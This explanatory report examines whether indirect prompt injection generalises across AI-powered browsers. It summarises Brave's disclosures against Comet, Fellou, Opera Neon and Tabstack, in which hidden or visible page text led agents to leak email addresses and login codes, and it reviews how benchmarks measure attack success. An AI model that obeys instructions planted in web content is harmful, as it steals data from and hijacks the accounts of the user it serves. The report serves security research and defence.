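# Whether prompt injection vulnerabilities generalise across AI-powered browsers

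## What are AI-powered browsers, and what is indirect prompt injection?

An AI-powered browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, in which a large language model reads web pages for the user. The user can ask the model to summarise an article, answer a question about the current page, or compare products across open tabs. In many AI-powered browsers, the model can also click, type, open pages and fill in forms, often while the user is signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. A browser whose model can act in this way is called an agentic browser.

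Most of the products date from 2025 or later. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser to a limited group in July 2025 and to desktop users generally that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released ChatGPT Atlas the same month. The idea is a little older. By early 2023, Microsoft's Edge had a chatbot sidebar that could read the current page.

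Indirect prompt injection is the main security problem specific to AI-powered browsers. An attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page, a comment or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or a flaw in the browser's code.

### One request, step by step

When a user asks for a summary of an open recipe page, the browser first has to turn the page into input a model can process. It can extract the text, take a screenshot, or pass along the page's structure, which is the tree of headings, links, buttons and form fields that the browser builds from the page's code. Many products combine these methods. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, needs one browser permission to read page text and another to click, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's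 *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Microsoft lists screenshots, the tabs open in the window and the user's cookies among the data used by the acting mode of Copilot, its assistant in Edge.

The software then places this material in the model's input, next to the request. This step is unusually easy to observe in Firefox because the user can see the result. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found that Firefox's "Summarize page" button writes a chat message containing the tab's title, the text of the page between a pair of markers, and a request for a concise summary with headings and bullet points. The model therefore receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text. The markers show where the page begins and ends, but they are text too, and nothing in the way a language model works forces it to treat the words between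 them only as material to summarize, not as instructions.

If the task is a summary, the model writes it and stops. If the task calls for action, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like open an address or click on a certain spot. Ordinary software carries out the request and feeds the result, which may be a new page or a fresh screenshot, back into the model's input. The model then chooses the next step. In Google's version, called auto browse, the clicking and typing happen on the user's own device while the model runs in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). A long task repeats this loop many times, and almost every round can bring in text that someone other than the user wrote.

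Microsoft's own warning uses the example of a recipe page. The user asks Copilot to order the ingredients, but hidden text on the page directs Copilot to go to a different site and collect sensitive information there. Neither the request nor the visible page gives the user reason to be suspicious.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something to make a chatbot drop its content rules or reveal the standing instructions its vendor gave it. Until 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed this arrangement. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of the indirect form, in which the attacker is someone other than the user.

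Their central argument is that an application which fetches outside text for a language model blurs the line between data and instructions. They compare processing such text to running arbitrary code. A conventional mail program can display a message containing an instruction without acting on it, because the program does not treat English text as commands. A language model can treat the text that way, and if it has tools for sending and deleting mail, it can also carry out the instruction.

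Greshake and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, code-completion tools and their own test applications. The targets included the Edge sidebar, so research on the attack covered an AI-powered browser from the start. Instructions on a page could steer the model even when a human reader could not see them. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible in several kinds of product, but did not measure how often it would work.

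The paper also classified the ways injected text can reach a model. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a model to fetch, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The possible harms included data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service. The paper also observed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. This matters more for agentic browsers than it did for the chatbots of 2023.

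Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse, though people often confuse them. The two can be combined, but an injection doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and a hidden instruction in one message tells Claude to forward the others to the attacker. Forwarding email is an ordinary task, so a filter that looks only for harmful requests can miss that this one came from an attacker rather than the user. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misunderstanding its user. Brave, which makes a browser with its own AI assistant, treats that as a separate risk.

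### A bank and a forum in two tabs

Browsers have long run code written by strangers, and they rely on two main protections to do so safely. A sandbox restricts web content's access to files on the computer, and the same-origin policy generally prevents one website from reading another's data.

An origin is the scheme, host name and port that identify where a page comes from. A bank's site and a discussion forum have different origins, and so do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same site. The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing content from another.

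A user might sign in to a bank in one browser tab and open an attacker-controlled forum in another. After the login, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the bank recognises the session. Until the session ends, anyone who can operate the browser can operate the account, subject to any further checks the bank imposes. The open forum page does the attacker little good, because the same-origin policy prevents its scripts from reading the balance or changing anything in the bank tab.

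Now suppose the user asks an agent to summarise a forum thread, and one of the posts contains hidden instructions to fetch the user's bank balance and publish it in a reply. If the model follows them and has access to both tabs, the agent reads the balance from the bank page, returns to the forum and posts it. No forum script accesses the bank page, so the same-origin policy does not block the attack. That policy restricts code according to the origin it came from, and the agent came from neither site. The agent acts with the user's authority, which includes reading the bank page and posting on the forum.

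Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such cases the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. They carried out this type of theft on Atlas in agent mode, between a page and an embedded frame from another origin rather than between two tabs. The access that makes the theft possible is also much of what people want from the product. For example, an agent has to read four origins to compare prices at four shops.

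Vendors also promote their agents' ability to use existing logins. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, announced that Google's agent Gemini Spark can, with permission, use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords to run errands on the web, and that it hands sensitive steps such as payments back to the user. Copilot in Edge inherits signed-in sessions through cookies, but Microsoft does not give it access to saved passwords.

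### Reading, acting, and where the assistant sits

An injection can do harm even if the product can only read pages. The model may give a false summary, or recommend a fraudulent site in the same confident tone it uses for everything else. But most of these attacks work only if the user believes the answer or follows the link. Once the model can click and type, the attacker no longer needs the user's cooperation, unless the software asks for the user's approval before acting.

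One product often does both, and a setting or subscription determines which functions a user gets. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) describes page summaries for all Android users in the United States and auto browse for paying subscribers only. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) noted at the launch that the Atlas chat panel automatically took in the context of the page alongside it. Agent mode was a separate, paid preview. A test result for "Atlas" or "Chrome" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode the testers had switched on.

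Browser assistants can also read more than before. Since May 2026, Copilot in Edge can, with the user's permission, reason across all open tabs and draw on browsing history and past chats, according to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026). An injected instruction can therefore exploit more private material, even where the model cannot click anything.

Assistants also differ in whether they are built into the browser or added as an extension. The maker of a browser with a built-in assistant controls both the browser and the assistant, so it can decide in the browser's code how much of a page the model receives. An extension works through permissions that the host browser grants it. This difference alone does not make extensions less secure, because a built-in agent with the same logins can reach many of the same accounts.

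In a third, more recent arrangement, the browser is inside the assistant's app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes one for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. That browser is separate from the user's own, so Claude does not see the user's logins unless the user imports them, whereas the Chrome extension works with the accounts already signed in, as Anthropic explains to administrators. Opera's *Neon, for you and your agents* describes the reverse, in which customers connect outside agents, including Claude and ChatGPT sessions, to Opera's browser. In that case, one company makes the browser and another trains the backbone model, the language model that drives the agent.

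### The products at the end of 2026

ChatGPT Atlas, the best-known of the early AI-powered browsers, no longer exists. OpenAI introduced it for macOS on 21 October 2025 and conceded the same day that instructions hidden in a page or an email could lead the agent to steal data from logged-in sites, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the company announced that it would retire Atlas (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave the last day as 9 August, and the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 confirmed the shutdown on 10 August (*OpenAI都撤了，AI浏览器只剩一条窄路*).

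OpenAI has shut down its Atlas browser, but the browser's functions survive in other products. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) describes a split between a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and an updated Chrome extension that answers questions about the current page and starts longer tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) also describes a cloud browser on OpenAI's servers, where agents finish tasks remotely, and attributes the closure to OpenAI merging its products into one app. Much of the published security research concerns Atlas, which nobody can now run, so new tests are needed to show whether the results hold for its successors.

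Comet, the other early stand-alone product, is still available. PPC Land reported that it was first offered only to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list, then became free to everyone on 2 October 2025. Versions for Android, iPhone and iPad came later. By July 2026, Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) described Comet as losing momentum and its rival Dia as retreating to business customers.

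| Product | Form | Reading | Acting | Account and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chrome extension; browser in desktop app | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Built in | All Android users in the US; also on desktop | Auto browse, for paying subscribers | Dsilva, August 2026; 9to5Google, January 2026 |
| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Built in | Generally available, across several tabs | "Browse with Copilot", for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US | Microsoft, May 2026 |
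| Comet (Perplexity) | Stand-alone browser | Yes, free | Yes | PPC Land, October 2025; Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Extension | All paid plans | All paid plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Leo (Brave) | Built in | Yes | Opt-in test feature, in a separate profile without the user's logins | Brave, May 2026 |
| Neon (Opera) | Stand-alone browser | Page summaries in the free version | Full features by subscription; outside agents can connect | Opera, undated |
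| Firefox (Mozilla) | Built in | "Summarize page" button | None found | Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 |

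## Where did the claim of a category-wide weakness come from?

Brave first described prompt injection as a problem for AI-powered browsers as a category in October 2025, two months after it published its first attack on another company's browser. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaws disclosed in 2025 and wrote them up with Shivan Kaul Sahib, the company's vice president for privacy and security. Brave reported each flaw privately to the vendor before publishing.

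### From Comet to the whole category

In the summer of 2025, Brave was building its own browsing agent and examined existing ones for comparison. On 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, Comet fed part of the open page to its model without separating it from the user's request.

In their demonstration, the attacker's text was hidden behind a spoiler tag in a comment on a Reddit thread. The user only clicked the button to summarise the page. Using the user's logged-in sessions, the agent collected an email address from the user's Perplexity account and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who read the reply could take over the Perplexity account. The attacker only needed to be able to comment on the website, not control it.

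Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave's report. Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, so Brave published its findings a week later. It then tested again and found that Comet was still vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. Both companies could be partly right, because a fix can stop the exact attack reported without stopping variations of it.

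Chaikin and Sahib made the broader claim in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on 21 October, which also described two more attacks. One was again on Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. They put text into an image in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly notice it. The text still reached the model along with the user's question, probably through text recognition, although they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public. A filter that checks only the text of a page would have missed the hidden text.

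The other attack, on a less widely known agentic browser called Fellou, required even less of the user. Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked the assistant to go there, even without a request for a summary. The browser had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but it treated visible text as trusted input.

The software developer Willison described the targets of the two attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a blog post named after Brave's. The Comet attack again targeted the email address in the user's Perplexity account. In the Fellou attack, the agent opened the user's Gmail to pass the title of a recent email to the attacker. Willison also noted that Brave had not made clear whether either vendor had fixed its product. Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October, and its timelines list no reply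 or fix for either.

Chaikin and Sahib concluded from these cases that indirect prompt injection was "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". They attributed it to browsers that keep no "clear boundaries between trusted user input and untrusted Web content" when building the model's input, and that can also take powerful actions for the user.

Brave based its claim about the entire category on only three browsers it had broken by the time of publication: Comet, Fellou and a third that it was not yet naming. None came from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Brave had chosen the publication date at least a week earlier and had given it to the maker of the third browser. The warning still looked like a response to OpenAI's Atlas, which launched the same day, as CyberGuy's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* pointed out.

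### Opera's low-risk flaw

The third browser was Opera Neon, then in early access. Chaikin and Sahib gave the details on 31 October in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*. The attacker's text was in a part of the page that the browser passed to the model but did not display. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address and sent it to the attacker's server.

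Opera at first closed the report without acting on it. Brave's timeline lists the reason as "Not Applicable". Opera says its bug-reporting system rejected the submission because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and that staff found it on 20 October during a routine check. They asked Brave to delay publication and had a fix in production less than eleven hours after finding the report. Brave confirmed early the next morning that its demonstration no longer worked.

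Opera rated the flaw as low-risk. It argued that an attacker would have to lure the user to a particular page and that the user would then have to give the right command. The second condition is easy to meet, since asking for a summary is an ordinary use of the product. Opera also reported that its team could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, because a model can respond differently to the same input. No other vendor in the series published a figure like this.

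### A broader and stronger claim in 2026

In June 2026, Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* described attacks on two quite different products. One, Mozilla's Tabstack, is a cloud service that lets other companies' software send an agent to browse the web. Brave asked it to summarise a page that contained invisible text. Instead of producing the summary, the agent went to another site, filled in a form with the user's request and the rest of the conversation, and submitted it. Tabstack offered a guardrail, a written instruction meant to limit the agent, but did not set one by default.

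Mozilla confirmed the flaw within a day of the report, and Brave verified the fix on 1 June. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* gives the same explanation as Brave, that a language model receives the user's intentions and other people's text as one stream. Mozilla now labels web content before the model sees it, but the fix relies mainly on software outside the model. This software restricts which kinds of form field the agent can fill in and, by default, stops it from submitting a form to a different host. These restrictions are meant to prevent data theft even when an injection misleads the model.

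The other product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as a person types on a Mac. Its model runs entirely on the user's computer. Text planted in a local document changed the suggestions, and Brave warned that the same weakness could make Cotypist suggest the user's login details. Cotypist cannot send data anywhere, and the user has to press a key to accept each suggestion. Its developers confirmed the problem the day after Brave reported it, but Brave's timeline lists no fix.

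Neither product is an AI-powered browser in the ordinary sense, although Tabstack's agent does much the same work. The June findings therefore add little to the count of vulnerable browsers, but they support Brave's point that running a model locally doesn't remove the danger. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, took the findings as a sign that the problem was industry-wide.

Over this period, Brave also came to describe the cause as harder to fix. In 2025 Chaikin and Sahib mostly described a mistake in how browsers assembled the model's input and advised vendors to separate the user's instructions from the page. By June 2026 Brave was calling the root cause architectural and arguing that nobody could fully solve the problem with current language models. The change is partly one of emphasis, because even in the first Comet post Chaikin and Sahib had warned that a model's output remains unsafe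 once it has read both kinds of text, however clearly the browser separates them. Some browsers could escape the problem altogether if it comes from a correctable mistake, but if the weakness lies in the models, better engineering can reduce the damage without guaranteeing that an injection will fail.

Chaikin spoke on the subject at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas, on 5 August 2026. Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, previewed his talk, "Attacking and Defending AI Browsers", as covering both attacks and Brave's experience of building defences. Aviatrix, a network security company, later summarised the findings from press coverage. According to the summary, hidden instructions in web content could lead to data theft and account takeover in Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser, despite standing instructions to the model, labels on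 untrusted content and requests for the user's approval. The summary adds Atlas to the browsers Brave had discussed, but it is second-hand and gives no product versions, success rates or vendor replies, so it is weak evidence of how any of the three performed that August.

### Four things "generalise" can mean

To say that a weakness generalises across AI-powered browsers can mean any of the following:

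1. The products share a cause.
2. Each product falls to some attack, though perhaps a different one each time.
3. One attack works unchanged on many products.
4. Attacks succeed about equally often on each product.

These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Cross-site scripting, in which a flaw in a website causes it to serve an attacker's code to visitors, illustrates the difference. A great many sites have had this flaw, for much the same reason, but an attack written for one site often fails on another, and some sites are far harder to exploit than others.

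Brave's disclosures are good evidence of a shared cause. In each product, outside text entered the model's input and the model treated it as a command. The planted text was in a hidden comment, an image, plain view or an invisible part of a page. Poor filtering of hidden text cannot fully explain the attacks, because visible text worked on Fellou. For Comet and Fellou, Brave inferred the cause from the browser's behaviour. The evidence for Tabstack is stronger because Mozilla could examine its own system, and it reached the same conclusion.

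Researchers outside Brave have also found a common weakness. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports attacks on several agentic browsers, with results ranging from false information to data leaks between sites. It gives the root cause as inadequate isolation, meaning that too little separates the agent from the user's other sites and data. This is compatible with Brave's explanation, because the missing boundary Brave describes lets an attacker influence the model, and poor isolation affects how much the attacker can then do.

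The series also supports the claim that each product is vulnerable to some attack, at least for the products Brave named, because one working demonstration shows that a product can fail. Comet is the clearest case, since Brave broke it through page text and later, after Perplexity had tried to fix it, through an image. Successful attacks on unrelated companies' browsers also make it more likely that the next browser will have a weakness of its own.

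Brave's disclosures don't prove that every AI-powered browser is vulnerable to prompt injection. Brave published the attacks that worked but gave no full list of the products it had tried. Its first post, for instance, mentions that the team also examined an agent called Nanobrowser but reports no result for it. Without knowing how many products resisted the attacks, a reader can't work out what share of the category is vulnerable. Sahib therefore goes further than the evidence when he writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on his own website, that the later disclosures "proved" that the entire industry is at severe risk.

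Brave's series cannot show whether a single attack transfers between browsers, because Brave used a different attack on each product and did not report trying the Neon page on Fellou, or the Fellou page on Comet. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions, which suggests that some attacks would have needed changes to transfer. If an attack does transfer, one malicious page can threaten the users of every browser, whereas an attacker whose page works on only one product has to reach that product's users. Other researchers have since tried the same technique on several products. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six products leaked data in one such test, by the security firm LayerX.

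The disclosures contain even less about relative success rates. A demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once, so a browser that fails on one attempt in ten can look identical in a video to one that fails on nine in ten. Opera's 10% is the only rate in the series, and it comes from the company's own tests of one attack on Neon. Without comparable figures for Comet or Fellou, we can't tell whether Neon was unusually resistant.

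An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. It would be unreliable against one chosen victim but could be worthwhile for an attacker who targets many people. If a thousand Neon users had asked for a summary of the malicious page and the attack had succeeded at Opera's rate of 10%, the attacker would have expected about a hundred email addresses.

### A competitor's evidence

Brave has a commercial interest in this claim because it makes a browser that competes with Comet, Neon and Fellou, and it was building its own agent when it began publishing its disclosures. The first Comet post opens with the agent planned for Brave's assistant, Leo, and ends with a promise of secure AI browsing for nearly 100 million users. Brave released an experimental version that December, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). None of the disclosures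 described here concerns an attack on Leo.

This interest could influence which products Brave tests, when it publishes and how broadly it words its conclusions. It has less influence on whether a reported attack works, because other people can check. Opera's team reproduced the attack on Neon. Mozilla's engineers reviewed records of the Tabstack agent's actions and confirmed that it had submitted the data. Both companies had good reason to dismiss a rival's report if it was wrong, but both changed their products. A fix is good evidence that a flaw existed but not that it was severe, since Opera hurried to repair a flaw that it considered low-risk.

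Sahib also writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. This is Brave's account of a competitor's decisions, so it deserves less weight than a vendor's account of its own fixes.

Brave applies the warning to its own product too. It called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" when it announced the feature. A second model checks the agent's planned actions against the user's request, but Brave tells users on its support site that this check cannot eliminate all risks. Brave deserves credit for its candour, though being candid also draws attention to the protections it offers.

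Work by Trail of Bits and the data security company Varonis, neither of which makes browsers, is a further check on Brave's account. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, last updated in April 2026, examines Leo alongside Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge for places where an attacker could break in. The findings on Fellou and on Comet's screenshots remain the least corroborated in Brave's series, because neither vendor is known to have confirmed them.

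## How is a security test of many AI browsers designed?

A comparison test repeats one basic trial many times on each browser. The testers give the browser a harmless request, such as summarising a page, and put an attacker's text somewhere the model will read it. Then they check whether the attack worked. They can report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker's goal is reached.

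The attack success rate depends heavily on how testers set up the test. Some choices raise or lower it for every browser, while others change which browser looks safest. Many published tests use research agents, which pair a language model with an automated browser, because they are easier to run than commercial products.

### What the attacker controls and knows

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do as an ordinary user of a website, who can change far less of it than its owner can. The tests ran on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could write posts, comments and reports of problems with a project, but could not change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's text.

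Some researchers have considered many earlier tests unrealistic because the attacker controlled the whole page. They pointed out that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect customers' card numbers without hijacking an agent. Still, whole-page control is worth testing too, because an agent that searches the web can land on a site the attacker built. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included both an attacker who owns an online form and one who can only post on a site.

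The choice of website also affects the results. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, tested the same attacker goals on three web platforms. Attacks succeeded most often on the chat service RocketChat, so a test that used only RocketChat would have made every agent look more vulnerable.

The testers also choose the user's request and decide how much the attacker knows about it. Evtimov and colleagues chose requests that agents of the time could easily handle, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post. In their main tests, the planted text referred to that request and presented the attacker's task as part of it. With generic text, written without knowledge of the request, the share of tests in which the agent left the user's task fell from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. Real attackers are somewhere in between, because they can't see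 the request but can guess that someone who opens a long thread may ask for a summary.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Evtimov and colleagues measured whether agents began to follow an injected instruction and whether they completed it. They wrote 21 attacker goals, including deleting a project, changing the email address on an account and sending private data to an outside server. Combining each goal with two user requests and two ways of planting the instruction gave 84 tests.

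GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether it had left the user's task. Fixed rules determined whether the attacker had succeeded, for example by checking whether the data had arrived at the attacker's server. Depending on the model and software, agents started on the attacker's task in 17% to 86% of the tests but finished it in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest figures on both measures. In its more vulnerable configuration, it started the attacker's task in 72 of the 84 tests and finished it in 14.

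Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and agents often clicked on the wrong thing or went back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved. All the models they tested are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current browsers.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Evtimov and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in two software setups. In the first, it started on the attacker's task in 29 tests and finished in two. In the second, it started in 45 and finished in none. The second setup therefore ranks worse on attacks started but better on attacks completed, although two successes in 84 tests are too few to establish a real difference in completion. The second setup also completed the user's own request in only 30% of the tests, compared with 75% for the first.

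Attack methods also ranked differently depending on whether the test counted diversions or completed attacks. Instructions carried in a link diverted o1 from its task in 41 of 42 tests, but it finished the attacker's task in only four. Instructions in plain text diverted it in 31 tests, and it finished in ten. The completion rate is a better measure of immediate harm, but the diversion rate is a better guide to whether the underlying weakness remains, because it depends less on the agent's skill.

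Even a successful attack may do little damage. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) ran short tests on two older models. The attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the successful ones only made the agent stop the user's task early. A single success rate that combined these cases with stolen passwords would be hard to interpret.

### Telling a defence from a failure

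An agent that can't fill in a web form will never send the attacker a password through one. The least capable agent can therefore appear to be the safest unless testers allow for this.

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each attack with a harmless task that required similar clicks and typing. If the agent completed the harmless task but not the attack, they counted a successful defence. If it completed neither, they left the case out of the attack success rate.

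This correction can change how agents compare. Agent-E, an open-source web agent, was capable enough for 61% of the cases to count, compared with 85% for another agent, Skyvern 2.0. Across three types of attack, including prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 20% of the cases that counted for Agent-E and 42% for Skyvern. Without the correction, the rates would have been about 12% and 36%, making Skyvern's rate almost three times Agent-E's instead of about twice.

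The method can overstate the attack success rate of a less capable agent, because a successful attack always counts, even if the agent would have failed the harmless task, but an unsuccessful attack counts only if the agent completes that task.

Testers also need a control, a version of the page without the attacker's text. Wu and colleagues included pages that gave the agent an opportunity to do something unsafe but did not instruct it to. One was a form for choosing courses that had a field for a credit card number, which an agent could fill in without being told to. In their prompt injection tests, the agent SeeAct acted unsafely in 50% of cases without an injected instruction and 49% of cases with one. Without the control, all of the failures on pages with an injected instruction would have seemed to be caused by prompt injection.

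### Who decides whether an attack worked

Fixed rules work well when success leaves a clear trace, such as a click on a certain button or a password in a form. Wu and colleagues put the recording code in the test pages, so they could test commercial agents without access to the vendors' internal logs. For text that an agent wrote freely, they used GPT-4o as a judge and had people check 672 of its decisions. The people agreed with 99.55% of them.

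A rule can still be too strict or wrong. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the data written on the attacker's page exactly matched the data the attack was meant to obtain, so a browser that leaked most of an address would pass. In Saban's tests of two newer models, the automatic checks initially recorded two successful attacks in 158 attempts. Both involved a task about a bank balance, and the correct balance had changed during the experiment. Saban excluded that task, which left no successes in 140 attempts. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that a benchmark can produce plausible numbers while measuring something other than what it is supposed to measure.

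Testers also have to decide how the simulated user responds when a browser asks for approval, such as before sending an email. A user who always refuses would make the browser look safer than it is in practice, while one who always approves would get little protection from being asked. *RedTeamCUA* reports average attack success rates of 66% for an agent built on GPT-4o and 8% for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and attributes part of the difference to Operator's built-in confirmations and safety checks.

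### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and repeated tries

A test with fixed attacks gives every browser the same text. This takes little work and makes the results easy to compare, but it favours a vendor whose model already rejects that wording. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after a failure and tries again, as a real attacker might. Adaptive tests are harder to compare, because a browser can look worse only because the testers spent more time on it.

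Attacks adapted to a specific agent can succeed far more often than existing ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that used simulated email, banking and travel tools instead of a browser. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had set aside for testing. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised success from a few percent to as much as 95% by adapting attacks to the agent.

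Even without changing the text, an attacker can benefit from trying again, because the model's responses vary. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A browser that stops 99% of attacks can therefore offer poor protection against someone who can try hundreds of times.

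Real attempts are not independent, however. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula with p = 57% gives almost exactly 100%. The formula fails partly because the attacks had very different goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. Some succeeded far more often than others, and repeating an attack that almost never works adds little.

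Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts whenever success rates differ between scenarios. Suppose an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each scenario it has still succeeded in only 1% of them, whereas the formula gives 63%.

Attempts can also depend on one another. If the model's settings make it answer in nearly the same way every time, repeating an identical attempt will rarely change the result. A vendor may block a malicious page after the first report. If the attacker adapts, each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly where they can.

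### Real pages, copies and versions

Live websites are realistic, but testing on them can expose private data or affect other people, and the pages may change between runs. Evtimov and colleagues ran their own copies of websites and filled them with content from the originals. Wang and colleagues mostly used synthetic pages to avoid collecting real users' data or posting an agent's output on real services. They also included a few saved copies of real pages.

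*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) raises the possibility that agents recognise mock-up websites and that this affects how vulnerable they are. An agent might be less cautious if it treats the site as a harmless exercise, or more cautious if it recognises a security test.

A test also needs to specify both the browser and its backbone model, because a model's resistance to attacks can vary between agents and a browser can run on more than one model. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in several web agents. It resisted 84% of the attacks that counted in Agent-E, but only 43% in Skyvern 2.0. Wang and colleagues tested Comet with three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

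Version numbers help other researchers repeat a test. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, used fixed versions of its two open-source agents. Fixing the version is harder with a commercial browser, because the vendor can change the software or the model between tests. Developers also withdraw old models. Saban planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which several earlier studies had used, but Anthropic had already withdrawn it. Saban also examined six earlier studies and found that, for four of them, the main target was no longer available and the researchers had not released the exact attack text, so nobody can fully repeat those tests.

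### Why closed browsers get few runs

Researchers can start an open-source agent from a script, reset it after each trial and repeat this hundreds of times. With a closed commercial browser, a person often has to type the request, watch the result and prepare the accounts and pages for the next trial. Recording the result on the page, as Wu and colleagues did, removes the need for internal logs, but someone may still have to operate the browser.

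Wang and colleagues ran each open-source browser 100 times for every combination of websites they tested. They ran Comet and Atlas only three times per combination because those browsers "require manual execution". For the same reason, they used adaptive attacks only on the open-source browsers. Comet and Atlas, the best-known products, therefore faced fewer and weaker attacks than the open-source browsers.

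A success rate based on three attempts is very uncertain. Testers usually express that uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula works badly for small samples. For two successes in three attempts, it gives an interval of 13% to 120%. For no successes, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the browser perfectly safe.

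The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If n is the number of attempts and p̂ is the observed success rate, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The terms containing z² pull the estimate towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when it is large.

| Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
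|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
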